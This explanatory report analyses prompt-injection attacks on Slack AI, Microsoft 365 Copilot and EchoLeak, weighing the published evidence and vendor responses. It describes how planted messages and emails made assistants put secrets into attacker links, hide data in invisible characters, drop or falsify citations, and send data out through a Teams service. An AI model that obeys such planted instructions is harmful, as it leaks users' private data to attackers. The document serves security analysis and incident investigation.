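Rehberger's web page contained both the instructions and the secret. In an attack on Slack AI the following year, the instructions and the secret were in separate messages, in channels that different people could read, and Slack AI's answer cited only the message with the secret. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the AI security company PromptArmor on 20 August 2024, describes this attack and a variant that displays a phishing link.

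### A private key and a public message

The secret was an API key, a string that programs use like a password to access an online service. A user kept it in a private Slack channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same workspace but could not open that channel. According to Slack, only members of a private channel can see its messages in search results.

The attacker then created a public channel, remained its only member, and posted a message there. Any full member of a workspace can find and read a public channel, though guests cannot. Other people would see this one only if they searched for it, so in practice nobody would have noticed it. Slack AI searches every public channel in the workspace, so it could use the message when answering the victim even though she had not joined the channel.

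The victim had permission to read both messages, but the attacker did not. A search with the attacker's permissions would never have found the key, so the attacker had to wait for the victim to ask a question.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, divides the planted message into three parts. The first was the name of the key, written as if the key itself would follow, so that a search for the key would find the message. The second was an instruction to reply with a given text and replace a placeholder word in it with the other key, which meant the attacker did not need to know the key. The third was the text itself, an error message with a link for logging in again that had the placeholder in its address.

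When the victim asked Slack AI for her key, it replied with the error message and the link. Hovering over the link showed an address on the attacker's website that contained her key. Clicking it would have sent the key to that website, where the attacker could have read it in the server's log. PromptArmor shows the address but no log entry, so its published evidence doesn't show the key being sent. This gap is small, because browsers always send the part of the address that contained the key.

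### What the answer shows about its source

PromptArmor could not see Slack AI's context. It inferred that the planted message was there because the answer reproduced the message's wording and web address, and it writes that Slack AI "clearly ingested" the message.

The wording alone would be weak evidence. Software often fails to load things and asks people to log in again, which is why the attacker's text looked harmless. The link's address is much stronger evidence, as it was for the link that Greshake and colleagues got from Bing Chat. In May 2024, Slack told users that answers to their questions came only from Slack messages they could access, so a link to the attacker's website almost certainly came from a message in the workspace.

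The key in the link's address shows that the model carried out the planted message's instruction to replace the placeholder word with the key. If Slack AI had merely quoted the message, the link would still have contained the placeholder.

Which message Slack AI had read is less certain. Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection* calls the attacker's channel #slackaitesting4, and Slack's reply to PromptArmor mentions #slackaitesting2, so the workspace probably had several test channels. If one of the others contained an earlier draft of the payload with the same address, the answer could have come from either message. PromptArmor does not say what the other channels contained. The key distinguishes this payload from the one in PromptArmor's phishing demonstration, which was not designed to extract data. Both payloads used the same website and the same invitation to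 log in again.

Text written by PromptArmor therefore almost certainly caused the answer, and that text was probably the message in the attacker's channel. Repeating the question without that message would hardly strengthen the first conclusion, since Slack AI had no other plausible way to produce the address. It could strengthen the second, because if the link still appeared, it would have come from another copy of the text.

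MITRE reports that Slack AI retrieved and executed the instructions but gives no evidence for either. Its entry lists the retrieval of the key as a separate step after Slack AI had begun following the instructions, whereas PromptArmor writes that the victim's question brought both messages into the context together. The entry also prints the payload with a different web address from PromptArmor's, so searching a workspace for that address would not find the message PromptArmor used.

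### One correct citation

Slack AI marks its citations with numbers in brackets. A user can hover over a number to see a snippet of the cited message, or click it to open the original. Slack advised users to "lean on citations". It said in its security documentation, under a question about preventing misleading information, that the citations refer to the source message that informed the answer.

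The answer with the victim's key cited only her own private channel. Like Ines in the earlier example, she would have checked the citation and found only her own note. PromptArmor says this violates correct citation behaviour, because an answer should cite every message that contributed to it.

The citation in Slack AI's answer was both correct and faithful, as Wallat and colleagues define those terms. The fault was that the answer did not also cite the attacker's message, and nobody can detect that omission by checking the existing citations.

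Slack AI did not cite the attacker's message, even though the payload contained no request about citations. In EchoLeak a year later, the attacker's email included a request that the assistant not mention the email. MITRE's *Citations* defines a technique in which attackers manipulate an assistant's references. It lists wrong citations, invented ones, and accurate ones that lead to the attacker's own material, but not missing ones. A security team that used this list to decide what to look for could overlook the Slack AI case.

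The search results were not much help either. Slack displays the AI answer above an ordinary list of results, and PromptArmor writes that the planted message was not on the first page of that list. In a screenshot caption, PromptArmor makes the stronger claim that the message does not appear anywhere in the results. If true, that would be hard to reconcile with Slack's assurance that its AI answers never surface anything a regular search would not. The caption probably describes only the results in the screenshot.

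Even on the weaker claim, the list did not reliably show what the model had read. Slack says its own software finds and sorts the most relevant information before sending it to the language model. The planted message must have ranked high enough to reach the model, but too low for the victim to see without scrolling.

PromptArmor also concluded that an attacker might be able to steal a secret without referring to it specifically, because the list contained other messages about API keys. This is a prediction, since the payload in the demonstration named the key exactly.

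### The phishing link and its citation

In PromptArmor's phishing demonstration, the attacker again posted in a public channel with no other members. This time the message mentioned a particular person, such as the victim's manager, and told Slack AI to show a link for logging back in. When the victim asked about that person's messages, Slack AI displayed the link. The answer contained no private data, and its citation pointed to the attacker's channel.

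Here the victim could have found the source with one click on the citation. It would have taken her to a message in a channel she had never joined, and the address in that message would have matched the one Slack AI had just shown her, confirming that she had found the right message.

PromptArmor says the citation behaviour seems "fairly stochastic", meaning it varies by chance. It reports one citation outcome for each of its two demonstrations and gives no rate over repeated runs. PromptArmor may have seen more runs than it describes, but the two published results do not show that chance was involved.

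In the key theft demonstration, two messages contributed to the answer, and Slack AI cited the one containing the information the victim had asked for. In the phishing demonstration, the planted message apparently supplied the whole answer. A system could produce both results every time if it always cited the source of the requested information and never cited a message that only told it how to reply.

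A short calculation shows how little two results can establish. Suppose that in each demonstration Slack AI cites the attacker's message with the same probability *p*, independently of the other. The chance that it omits the message in the first and cites it in the second is then:

(1 − *p*) × *p*

This probability is at most 1 in 4, when *p* is one half. Such a fixed rule would produce the pair with certainty, so the results are at least four times as likely under the rule. That is only weak evidence for the rule, because it is easy to invent a rule that fits two results after seeing them. Asking each question 20 times and counting the citations would be far more informative.

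If Slack AI's citations vary by chance, an investigator can repeat the victim's question until the answer cites the attacker's message. Repeating it won't help if a fixed rule leaves that message out of the citations.

### What the victim could have found

PromptArmor calls the theft of the key "very difficult to trace", which is fair if the victim relies on the citation and the first page of results. She could also have searched the workspace for the name of the website in the link she was shown. The planted message contained that name in plain text, and messages in public channels show up in other members' search results, so the search would probably have found the message and the account that posted it. PromptArmor does not report trying this.

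To trace the attack, the victim would have needed a reason to be suspicious, and an error message is a weak one. She would also have needed to act quickly, because Slack says that search answers disappear when the user closes them or moves away, and that it does not store them on devices or servers. Slack still said this in early 2026. If she had clicked the link, her browser history would probably contain the address with the key in it. If she had neither clicked nor taken a screenshot, an investigator a week later would have no answer to examine. The attacker might also have deleted the message by then, in which case asking the question again would produce nothing unusual.

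### Slack's objection

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. When Slack asked for more information the next day, PromptArmor sent further videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. After another exchange of questions, Slack replied on 19 August that it considered the evidence insufficient.

Slack's reason, which PromptArmor quotes, was that the information requested in the first video "has been posted to the public channel #slackaitesting2 as shown in the reference". Slack added that all members of a workspace can search and view public messages, whether or not they have joined the channel, and that this was intended behaviour.

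Read literally, Slack's objection was about the data source. If the key was already in a public channel, the attacker could have read it there, and the video did not show a leak from a private channel. This is a reasonable objection to a demonstration, and a citation is suitable evidence for it. PromptArmor's complaint was mainly about the instruction source. It accepted that the planted message was public, but objected that Slack AI had followed its instructions while handling a private key.

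Slack may also have confused the two sources. The planted message began with the name of the key, as if the key would follow. Someone at Slack who opened the reference and found that message in a public channel could easily have concluded that the key was public. If so, the answer in the video would have cited the attacker's message, unlike the answer in PromptArmor's published screenshots. That difference would have given PromptArmor another reason to call the citations variable.

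The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. The channel mentioned in Slack's reply might have been the attacker's channel in an earlier test, or one where the testers had posted the key. PromptArmor's post doesn't describe the first video or address Slack's point about it. It cites Slack's reply only to confirm that Slack AI is supposed to search public channels the user has not joined.

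Outside commentators sided with PromptArmor. Willison's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024) took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem. Techzine's *Slack AI tricked into helping hackers steal data* objected that Slack's point about public channels covered only a small part of the method. They were right about the second half of Slack's reply. Every member's access to public channels explains how the planted message could reach the victim's context, but does not defend against the instructions in it. However, neither commentator reports having seen the video, so neither could say whether the key in it was private.

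PromptArmor could have settled that question with a simple recording of the member list for the channel containing the key, followed by a search from the attacker's account that failed to find the key. If the key then appeared in the link in the victim's answer, it would have had to come from a private source. The planted message would still have needed separate evidence, but Slack could no longer have argued that the information was public.

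The roles of the two channels confused other readers as well. Willison called the attack "a little hard to follow", and PromptArmor edited its post to clarify that the attacker is not in the private channel and the victim does not have to be in the public one.

### What Slack conceded

PromptArmor published its post the day after Slack's reply, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said it had investigated a scenario in which, under very limited and specific circumstances, someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data". It said it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data.

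A Slack spokesperson was slightly more explicit in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, saying that an attacker could have crafted a phishing link to trick another user into sharing sensitive data. So two days after calling the evidence insufficient, Slack had accepted that one member could use Slack AI to obtain another's data.

Slack conceded little about how the attack happened. Neither statement mentions planted instructions, private channels or citations. "Phishing" usually means tricking a user into handing over information, such as by typing a password into a fake login page. In the theft of the API key, the victim only had to click the link, because Slack AI had already put the key in it. Slack's wording fits the phishing demonstration better, although the reference to sensitive data covers both.

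SC Media reported that Slack's statement did not name PromptArmor or directly confirm that Slack had fixed the problem PromptArmor described. There is little doubt that the statement was about PromptArmor's report, since it referred to a security researcher's blog post of 20 August. Slack also did not explain how the patch works, which matters more for attribution. The patch may have stopped Slack AI from displaying such links, from following such instructions, or both. The statement does not indicate that Slack AI would now cite every message that influenced an answer.

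Slack did not say what it had checked when looking for unauthorised access. It could have searched public channels for messages that resembled the payload, but if it did not store past search answers, as its documentation states, it could not have reviewed them. The log of any click would have been on the attacker's server. Slack's finding is therefore less reassuring than the same finding from a company that kept the answers.

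### Files, predicted but not tested

Slack AI originally searched only messages. On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor first contacted Slack, Slack AI also began using uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an attacker, even one without a Slack account, could achieve the same effects by hiding instructions in a PDF that somebody then uploaded to Slack. It said it had finished testing before the change and had not tried this attack.

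Press reports did not always distinguish attacks PromptArmor had tested from those it had not. Techzine wrote that an injection through an uploaded PDF was already possible, while SC Media reported that PromptArmor had not tested it. SC Media asked Salesforce, Slack's parent company, about attacks through files, but Salesforce did not answer that question. In November 2024, Slack still included files in its AI answers by default, though workspace owners and administrators could restrict this.

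The planted message in PromptArmor's demonstration came from the attacker's own account, so finding it would lead directly to the attacker. If the attack worked through files, finding the source of the instructions would not, because a PDF would appear under the name of the colleague who uploaded it. That colleague might have downloaded it from a website without noticing the hidden text.

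## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024: malicious emails and documents

In the Slack AI attack, Slack AI searched for the victim's key because she had asked for it. In Johann Rehberger's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which he reported to Microsoft earlier in 2024, the user asked about only one email, but Copilot also searched for another. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the attack from the planted email to the stolen data.

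### From the planted email to the decoded link

Rehberger put his payload in an email, though a shared document would also have worked. When the user asked Copilot about the email, the payload instructed Copilot to search the mailbox for a particular message and answer the user with a link to Rehberger's website. The link's address contained the text of that message in characters that Copilot's interface did not display, so the link looked short and harmless. A click would send the full address to Rehberger's server, where he could decode the hidden text.

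Rehberger demonstrated this with sales figures and with the login confirmation codes that Slack sends by email. Since he had written the planted email, he knew what instructions it contained. In the version he published, Copilot was also instructed to call itself "Copirate", a marker similar to the pirate greeting on Bing Chat. In the login code demonstration, the screen showed Copilot searching for a Slack confirmation code, although the user had not asked for one. The link led to Rehberger's own website, and the hidden part of the link decoded to the contents of the other email.

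A match between the decoded text and a message in the victim's mailbox is evidence of the data source, but its strength depends on the data. A login code is stronger evidence because it is random and normally appears in one message. A six-digit code that the model made up would match the real one about once in a million times. A sales figure is weaker evidence because it might be in an email, a spreadsheet and three presentations, and the link would not show which of them Copilot had read. The printed payload removes that doubt because it gives the subject line and date of the email to fetch, so an investigator who found the instruction source would also learn what the data source was.

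The payload also contained a short greeting as a sample of hidden text. If the link had decoded to that greeting, it would have shown that Copilot had read the payload, but not that any email had leaked.

Decoding the link shows what a click would send. An investigator would need the victim's browser history or the server's log to find out whether she clicked. The hidden text would be easier to notice there than in the chat, because browsers convert its invisible characters into visible codes when they request a page.

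### The search that nobody had asked for

Rehberger writes that Copilot searched for the Slack codes "because an email it analyzed said so". The search is better evidence for this causal claim than a citation would be.

The model chooses its citations as part of the answer, after reading the payload, so a citation can show at most that Copilot had an item and that the item supports a statement. Copilot searches before it answers, and the wording of a search can be compared with both the user's request and the email. A request for the email's main points does not explain a search for a login code, but an instruction in the email does. As in Logue's attack, the messages that the search found cannot have caused it. The search is therefore evidence for the two claims in the middle of the chain, that the payload reached the model and that it changed what the model did.

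This is more convincing when the search is odd. If the planted email had been about trouble logging in to Slack, Copilot might have looked for a code just to be helpful. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a researcher at the security company Zenity, gives a clearer example in Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection*. He asked Copilot about a company called Gamma LLC, and a planted document made it search the web for the NBA champions, which had nothing to do with the company. In his 2026 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger describes a user who has a malicious Word document open and types only "hi there". Copilot then searches for an email about "the code". A greeting doesn't call for a search, so the instruction must have come from elsewhere in the context.

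The search does not show where in the context the instruction was. Rehberger's user had asked about a single email, so there were few possible sources. If she had asked for a summary of the week's mail, the search would have been just as strange, but any of those messages could have caused it. An investigator would have to read them for a mention of login codes, then check the earlier conversation and Copilot's saved memories.

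The search also does not show that Copilot used what it found, or that anything left the company. Establishing those requires evidence of the link and the click. Somebody also has to notice the search while it is on the screen, and a user waiting for a summary has little reason to read the status line.

### Microsoft's change of assessment

Rehberger first reported only the hidden characters, on 17 January 2024. Microsoft's Security Response Center closed the ticket the next day as low severity. He objected that the problem would not be minor as part of a longer attack, and got no response. On 10 February he opened a new ticket demonstrating the whole attack on sales data, and three days later Microsoft opened an internal case. He sent the version that stole Slack codes on 14 March.

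Invisible characters can leak private data only if something first puts the data into them. The January ticket showed how to hide data in a link, but not that an outsider's email could make Copilot fetch the data. Microsoft's rating was defensible for the hiding technique alone, but it poorly reflected the overall risk, as Rehberger had pointed out within a day.

In April, Microsoft asked for time until the end of May, and Rehberger agreed to leave the attack out of a conference talk. In mid-May, the company was still working on a comprehensive fix. By 2 July, Rehberger's demonstration no longer worked. He presented the attack at a conference on 24 August, after Microsoft reviewed a draft of his post and raised no concerns. SC Media's *‘ASCII Smuggling’ attack exposes sensitive Microsoft Copilot data* dates the post to 26 August.

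Microsoft did not explain what it had changed, and Rehberger got no answer when he asked for details of the fix. He had recommended that Copilot stop displaying hidden characters and clickable links, and stop running searches automatically. He noticed that the exploit no longer worked and that links had apparently not appeared for some months, but he did not know why the exploit had stopped working.

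As with the Bing Chat fix, a repeat test that produced no link would have provided little evidence about the email, because Copilot might still have been following the payload. But if the search for the code had still appeared on the screen, that would have been strong evidence against the email.

Rehberger warned that prompt injection itself was still possible. In *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, Underhill (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Permiso could manipulate Copilot's summaries with text in emails.

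### Bargury's demonstrations at Black Hat

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, presented further attacks on Copilot at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 8 August 2024, according to Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*. Three of the demonstrations in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) start with planted content. The first is the earnings test with two web addresses, the second changes a company's bank details, and the third leads the user to a phishing website.

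In Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), Bargury writes that an attacker needs to send only one email, Teams message or calendar invitation, and that the victim does not have to open it. Copilot could even read Teams messages from outsiders that the user had not accepted. An investigator who asked the victim which emails she had read could therefore miss the source. The attacker must, however, guess roughly what the victim will ask, so that Copilot retrieves the message.

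The bank details demonstration matters most for attribution. A user who needs to pay a supplier asks Copilot for its account details, and Copilot gives the attacker's instead. In a list of materials, Bargury credits the demonstration to Sharbat and says it works "while keeping original file references for trustworthiness". MITRE explains that the planted email contained the false details, worded to match the user's question, and instructions that controlled the reference in the answer. Willison, in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, describes a video in which the attacker's information appears beside an incorrect reference to a source document. None of the three sources gives a success rate.

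The account number served as a marker string and is the best evidence that the email caused the answer. The email supplied both the instructions and the false information, but the answer's reference pointed to a different item. The evidence shows only that Copilot displayed a wrong number. The user would also have to make the payment for any money to be lost.

An earlier attempt by Sharbat gives some idea of what Copilot would have answered without the attack. In the preceding post of his Zenity Labs series, also titled *Indirect Prompt Injection*, he planted a file meant to make Copilot print emojis when he asked for Gamma Inc.'s bank details. Copilot instead gave the real details from the real Excel file. After Sharbat reworded the planted file's instructions, Copilot printed the emojis. This suggests that the wording made the difference, but Sharbat gives no counts of attempts or successes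 and does not establish whether Copilot had retrieved the planted file on the failed attempt.

Microsoft said it was investigating the reports, according to MITRE. Bargury wrote that the company's controls neither stopped nor detected the attack as of 11 August 2024, and that he was still working with Microsoft on mitigations. He also criticised Microsoft for requiring customers to buy another of its products to monitor Copilot properly.

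### References to the wrong file

Bargury's slides show why an attacker would want to control the references. One shows malicious emails listed beside genuine search results, with the comment "References enable detection". Sharbat had run into this problem in Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning*. In a shared file, he claimed that he would be the next chief executive of Microsoft, and Copilot repeated the claim to another user. But Copilot also named the file, and the user could see who had written it, so Sharbat called the attack "not perfect".

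Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* describes how the model wrote a number for a reference and the application replaced it with the matching item from a list of sources. According to Bargury's slides, the model never saw the reference details that the application displayed. A reference could therefore falsely connect a statement to a file and still have a genuine file name and a working link, because the application supplied both.

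Sharbat and his colleague Gal Malka found that they could make Copilot show references it would otherwise have left out, but only to items already in its context. They typed their requests themselves rather than planting them. The same limit probably applies to a planted payload, because the application uses the same list of context items in both cases. If so, even a false reference is evidence that Copilot retrieved the cited file for that answer. The planted email was probably on that list too, so an investigator who could obtain the list would have only a few possible sources to check.

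In the phishing demonstration, the user asked how to open an administration page for one of Microsoft's products. The payload made Copilot search the web for the attacker's site and print a harmless phrase followed by a numbered reference, which seems to have been the bait. Anyone who followed it would reach the phishing site but learn nothing about the message that had made Copilot search for it.

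### False and missing citations

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack in which text in a document stops Copilot from citing its source. A reader who sees no citation at least knows that she must look for the source herself. Slack AI's omission was harder to notice because its answer did have a citation.

A false citation can do more harm at first, because it sends the investigator to a file that doesn't contain the injection, and perhaps to a colleague who only kept the supplier's details up to date. But opening the cited file exposes the error, which it did not do with Slack AI's citation. The user finds a different account number there from the one in Copilot's answer. She can then stop the payment and search her mail for the false number, which should lead her to the planted email.

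The check works only if the file has not changed since Copilot answered. If a colleague has since updated the bank details, the investigator needs the earlier version. Otherwise she might decide that Copilot quoted an old number correctly, or that somebody tampered with the file.

A wrong citation is also weak evidence of an attack, because assistants make such mistakes without one. An example in "ConfusedPilot" may include such a mistake. An employee called Eve shares a false sales report that contradicts a real one by her manager, Alice, but gives Copilot no instructions. Copilot's answer includes both versions and links to both reports, but the reference numbers are swapped in the printed answer, so Eve's version is cited to Alice's report and Alice's version to Eve's. The passage credited to Eve also includes some of Alice's revenue figures. RoyChowdhury and colleagues do not comment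 on either mismatch, and both may be errors in the paper. An investigator who relied on the reference numbers would blame Alice for the false report.

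## EchoLeak, 2025: an email that asked not to be cited

In Rehberger's attack on Copilot, the user had asked about the malicious email, so an investigator would have known where to look first. In EchoLeak, the user asks an ordinary work question, Copilot finds the attacker's email in her mailbox, and private data leaves the company without her clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Both companies made it public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's own account.

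### From an outside email to the attacker's server

Someone outside the company sends an employee an email that looks like a collection of staff guides. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot about a subject the guides cover, such as leave. Copilot then retrieves the email along with other items that match the question. The email instructs the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image. The browser requests the image through a Microsoft Teams service, which passes the request on to the attacker's server.

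Ravia counts four safeguards that failed: the classifiers that should catch injected instructions, the filter that removes outside links from answers, the content security policy, and the references that should have named the email. The classifiers' failure also matters after the attack, because the audit record's field for detected injections probably would not have flagged an email that the classifiers had let through.

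Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. Rehberger's image attack on Bing Chat had needed no click either, but the user had to have the attacker's page open. Ravia bases his claim on that difference. He writes that in earlier attacks, the user pointed the chatbot at the malicious content, or the attacker could steal only limited kinds of data.

The EchoLeak victim still has to ask Copilot about a topic the email mentions before the attack begins, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. SecurityWeek's version fits Ravia's account better. If it is right, the email could arrive in March and cause a leak in April, and an investigator who searched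 only the mail that came in just before the leak would miss it.

An investigator would also lack a clue that was useful in Rehberger's attack, the search that nobody had asked for. Goldman writes that Copilot looks through internal files on the email's instructions, but Ravia describes no extra search. His payload took data already in the context, which could include the chat history, items Copilot had retrieved for the user's question, and details such as the names of the user and her organisation.

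The payload also let the model choose the data. Rehberger's email named the message to fetch, whereas Aim's would name the attacker's server but not the data source.

### What Aim published for each claim

The first two of the four claims are that Copilot retrieved the email and that the payload reached the model. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email when Aim asked "about various topics". He does not list the topics or say how many questions Aim asked or how often the email failed to appear. The only measurement in his article is a similarity score from an OpenAI embedding model, which converts text into numbers for searching. The score concerns a technique that the final email did not use, and Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used.

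Aim could not see Copilot's context, so it presumably inferred retrieval from the leak. That inference is sound when a leak occurs, because the model cannot follow an email it has not received. When nothing leaks, either Copilot did not retrieve the email or the model ignored it. As long as nothing blocks the image, the two possibilities combine like this:

share of questions that leak data = share for which Copilot retrieves the email × share of those in which the model follows it

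Suppose that 30 of 100 questions cause a leak. Copilot might have retrieved the email 30 times and followed its instructions every time, or retrieved it 60 times and followed them half the time. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but in the second case an investigator could find 30 conversations in which Copilot retrieved the email and leaked nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the email was harmless.

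Aim has stronger evidence for its third claim, that the payload changed what the model did. The address of Aim's server, like the link in the Slack AI attack, could hardly have come from anything but Aim's own text.

Repeating the question without the email would mainly help distinguish that email from Aim's others. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot works. Ravia says Aim reported several versions of the attack. Earlier drafts with the same server address may still have been in the test mailbox, and Ravia's article does not mention Aim clearing the mailbox between tests.

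The fourth claim is that the data got out. Ravia describes how private text would end up in the attacker's log and calls the chain complete, but his article includes no log entry. Aim's landing page for EchoLeak offers a demonstration in which one email makes Copilot leak sensitive information, again without a success rate.

Microsoft's conduct supports Aim's account. According to Gruss, the company attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record of the flaw, shows that a catalogue number was reserved on 9 April and that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. A company is unlikely to do all this if it doubts that the leak is real. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw a lower score, 7.5. Both scores rate how much harm an attack could do, not how often Aim's email worked.

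### A second paper without a second test

Reddy and Gujral based their November 2025 paper on EchoLeak on public material, chiefly Aim's. They state in the limitations section that they "did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments". A reader could easily mistake the paper for independent confirmation, because it describes the attack in detail, with diagrams and sample answers, and at one point says which defences gave full coverage "in our tests", although the caption of the relevant table calls it theoretical. Citing the paper alongside Ravia's article as evidence that the attack worked would therefore count the same evidence twice.

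Some of the paper's details are less reliable than Ravia's. The payload it prints is worded differently from the parts Ravia quotes, so an investigator who searched a mailbox for the paper's version might be looking for sentences that Aim never sent. Reddy and Gujral also write that the victim could not have distinguished the result from a broken link or image, which is plausible, but they had no victim or test user to observe.

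They also describe EchoLeak as the first known case of an attacker's instructions causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, but Rehberger's server had received a secret from Bing Chat two years earlier. Both were researchers' demonstrations. Ravia's narrower claim, which depends on the user not having to open or mention the malicious content, is easier to defend.

### The request not to be mentioned

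In its email, Aim told the reader never to refer to the message and gave compliance as the reason. Ravia reports that this instruction was enough to keep the email out of Copilot's references. Gruss told Goldman that the user therefore can't trace what happened.

Ravia does not show what Copilot cited when the email lacked the request not to be cited. Slack AI had left the attacker's message out of its citations without any such request, so Copilot might have done the same. But Bargury's 2024 slides show Copilot listing malicious emails among its references. That makes it more likely that Aim's request kept the email out of the citations, though Copilot may have changed in the months between.

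A user who checked the references after EchoLeak might have been in the same position as the Slack AI victim. An answer about leave could have correctly cited the company's real leave policy.

Reddy and Gujral go further and classify the sentence as a failure of security logging, linking it to US government standards for audit records. Ravia's evidence does not establish this. He reports that the email was missing from the references the user saw, but does not discuss what Microsoft's audit record contained. Reddy and Gujral do not provide an audit record either.

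Gruss is right about a user who has only the answer, but this user still had the email in her mailbox. If she noticed a broken image and looked up its address, she would find the name of the attacker's server. The payload had to supply that name in some form, so searching her mail for it would probably turn up the email. Once she opened the email, its request not to be cited would be evidence against it.

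### The same instructions under many headings

An attacker who sends an email about one subject has to hope that the victim asks about it. Many search systems split a long document into passages and compare each passage with the user's question. Ravia assumed that Copilot works similarly, although Microsoft had not published the details. Aim therefore wrote a long email with headings for employee onboarding, common personnel questions, leave of absence and other subjects, and repeated the same instructions under each. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text.

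Every copy of the instructions would produce the same request to the same server, so an investigator could identify the email but perhaps not the passage that Copilot had followed. If the user asked about leave, Copilot most likely retrieved the passage under that heading, but it might have retrieved several passages or the whole email. Aim could have told the passages apart by putting a different address under each heading, but Ravia doesn't report that it did.

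The missing detail hardly matters for the company's immediate response, because deleting the email removes every copy. It causes more trouble in a test. Suppose an investigator deletes only the passage about leave, asks the question again, and sees the same leak. She might conclude that the passage had nothing to do with the first leak, when another copy had taken its place.

Ravia also describes spreading the copies over several emails, which Aim did not do. An investigator would then be unsure which email was the source, as well as which passage, and deleting the one she suspected would leave the others able to carry out the attack.

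The repetition might help her if there had been several leaks. A genuine email about parental leave should not turn up when people ask Copilot about onboarding. If the company's records list the items Copilot retrieved each time, she could look for one that appears in all the leaking conversations. A real staff handbook would also appear in many of them, so she would still have to read whatever she found.

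### A request that came through Microsoft

Aim first sent the stolen data through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and internal websites. That version worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, and the record of that acceptance could have led an investigator to the attacker's account. The final version used Teams and needed no invitation, so it left no such record.

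The victim company's network records would show her browser contacting Teams, as it probably did all day. Only a company that decrypts its employees' traffic could find the attacker's server and the stolen text inside the long Teams address. SearchLeak later disguised its traffic in the same way by going through Bing.

Accounts differ on what the attacker's log would contain. Ravia describes Microsoft's service as fetching the content itself, in which case the request would come from one of Microsoft's machines. Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another website. In that case the victim's browser would contact the attacker's server, and her company's network records could include that server's name. Reddy and Gujral allow for either possibility.

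Ravia's description is more likely to be right. Browsers also apply a content security policy to a redirect's destination, and Copilot's policy did not allow Aim's server, so a plain redirect should have failed. A single entry from Aim's server log would show which description is correct. Companies could then also decide whether to search old network records for unfamiliar servers, because they would find none if Ravia's description is right.

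### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia proposes the new term "LLM scope violation" for what the email did. A violation occurs when instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares the term to "stack overflow", which names one kind of buffer overflow, a memory error in conventional programs. He argues that this narrower name was important in developing a more specific defence, the stack canary, which is a value in memory that reveals when an overflow has overwritten it.

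On the day Aim published, Willison replied that the pattern was not new and did not need its own term. He saw it as the familiar fault of joining all the text into one sequence.

He is right that the pattern was not new. The Slack AI attack and Rehberger's theft of login codes from Copilot, both from 2024, fit Ravia's definition. Aim also had a commercial reason to promote the term, since Ravia's article advertises the company's product as protection against scope violations.

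Still, the term "scope violation" describes something that "prompt injection" does not. The pirate greeting on Bing Chat was an injection, but it used no private data. A scope violation always involves both an instruction source that the company has no reason to trust and a data source that it wants to protect. Anyone who reports one has to identify both, which most accounts of these attacks don't do.

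The term is less useful for deciding whether a suspected incident was an attack. An investigator can call a leak a scope violation only after establishing the third claim, that the email made the model use the data, and the definition gives her no new way to establish it.

If a developer keeps outside emails and internal files out of the same context, as Reddy and Gujral recommend, nobody needs to work out which text the model followed. An investigator could also rule out every outside email as the source of an answer that Copilot drew only from internal files. But Copilot could no longer combine a customer's email with the company's notes on that customer, which is presumably one of the reasons people buy it.

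### The claim that no customers were affected

Microsoft's spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Goldman's article reports this as Microsoft saying that its customers were unaffected. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports more cautiously that Microsoft had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Windows Central later reported Microsoft as saying that bad actors had not accessed sensitive user data.

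Ravia's article makes two different claims about whether the vulnerability affected customers. Its summary says that Aim is not aware of any affected customers, and its closing questions and answers say that Microsoft has confirmed there were none. The first claim is weaker, and how much it supports the second depends on how thoroughly someone looked. Gruss kept to the weaker claim when he told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of anyone targeting customers. Aim knew about its own tests but could not see other companies' mailboxes, so the stronger claim can only come from Microsoft.

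Microsoft's advisory does not describe an investigation. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the advisory on a vulnerability-tracking website, lists exploitation as "No" and has a paragraph saying that Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw and is publishing the entry for transparency. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, the advisory for the SearchLeak flaw a year later, contains the same paragraph, which appears to be standard text. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also marked EchoLeak's exploitation as "none" in an assessment dated 14 June 2025, but cited no investigation of its own.

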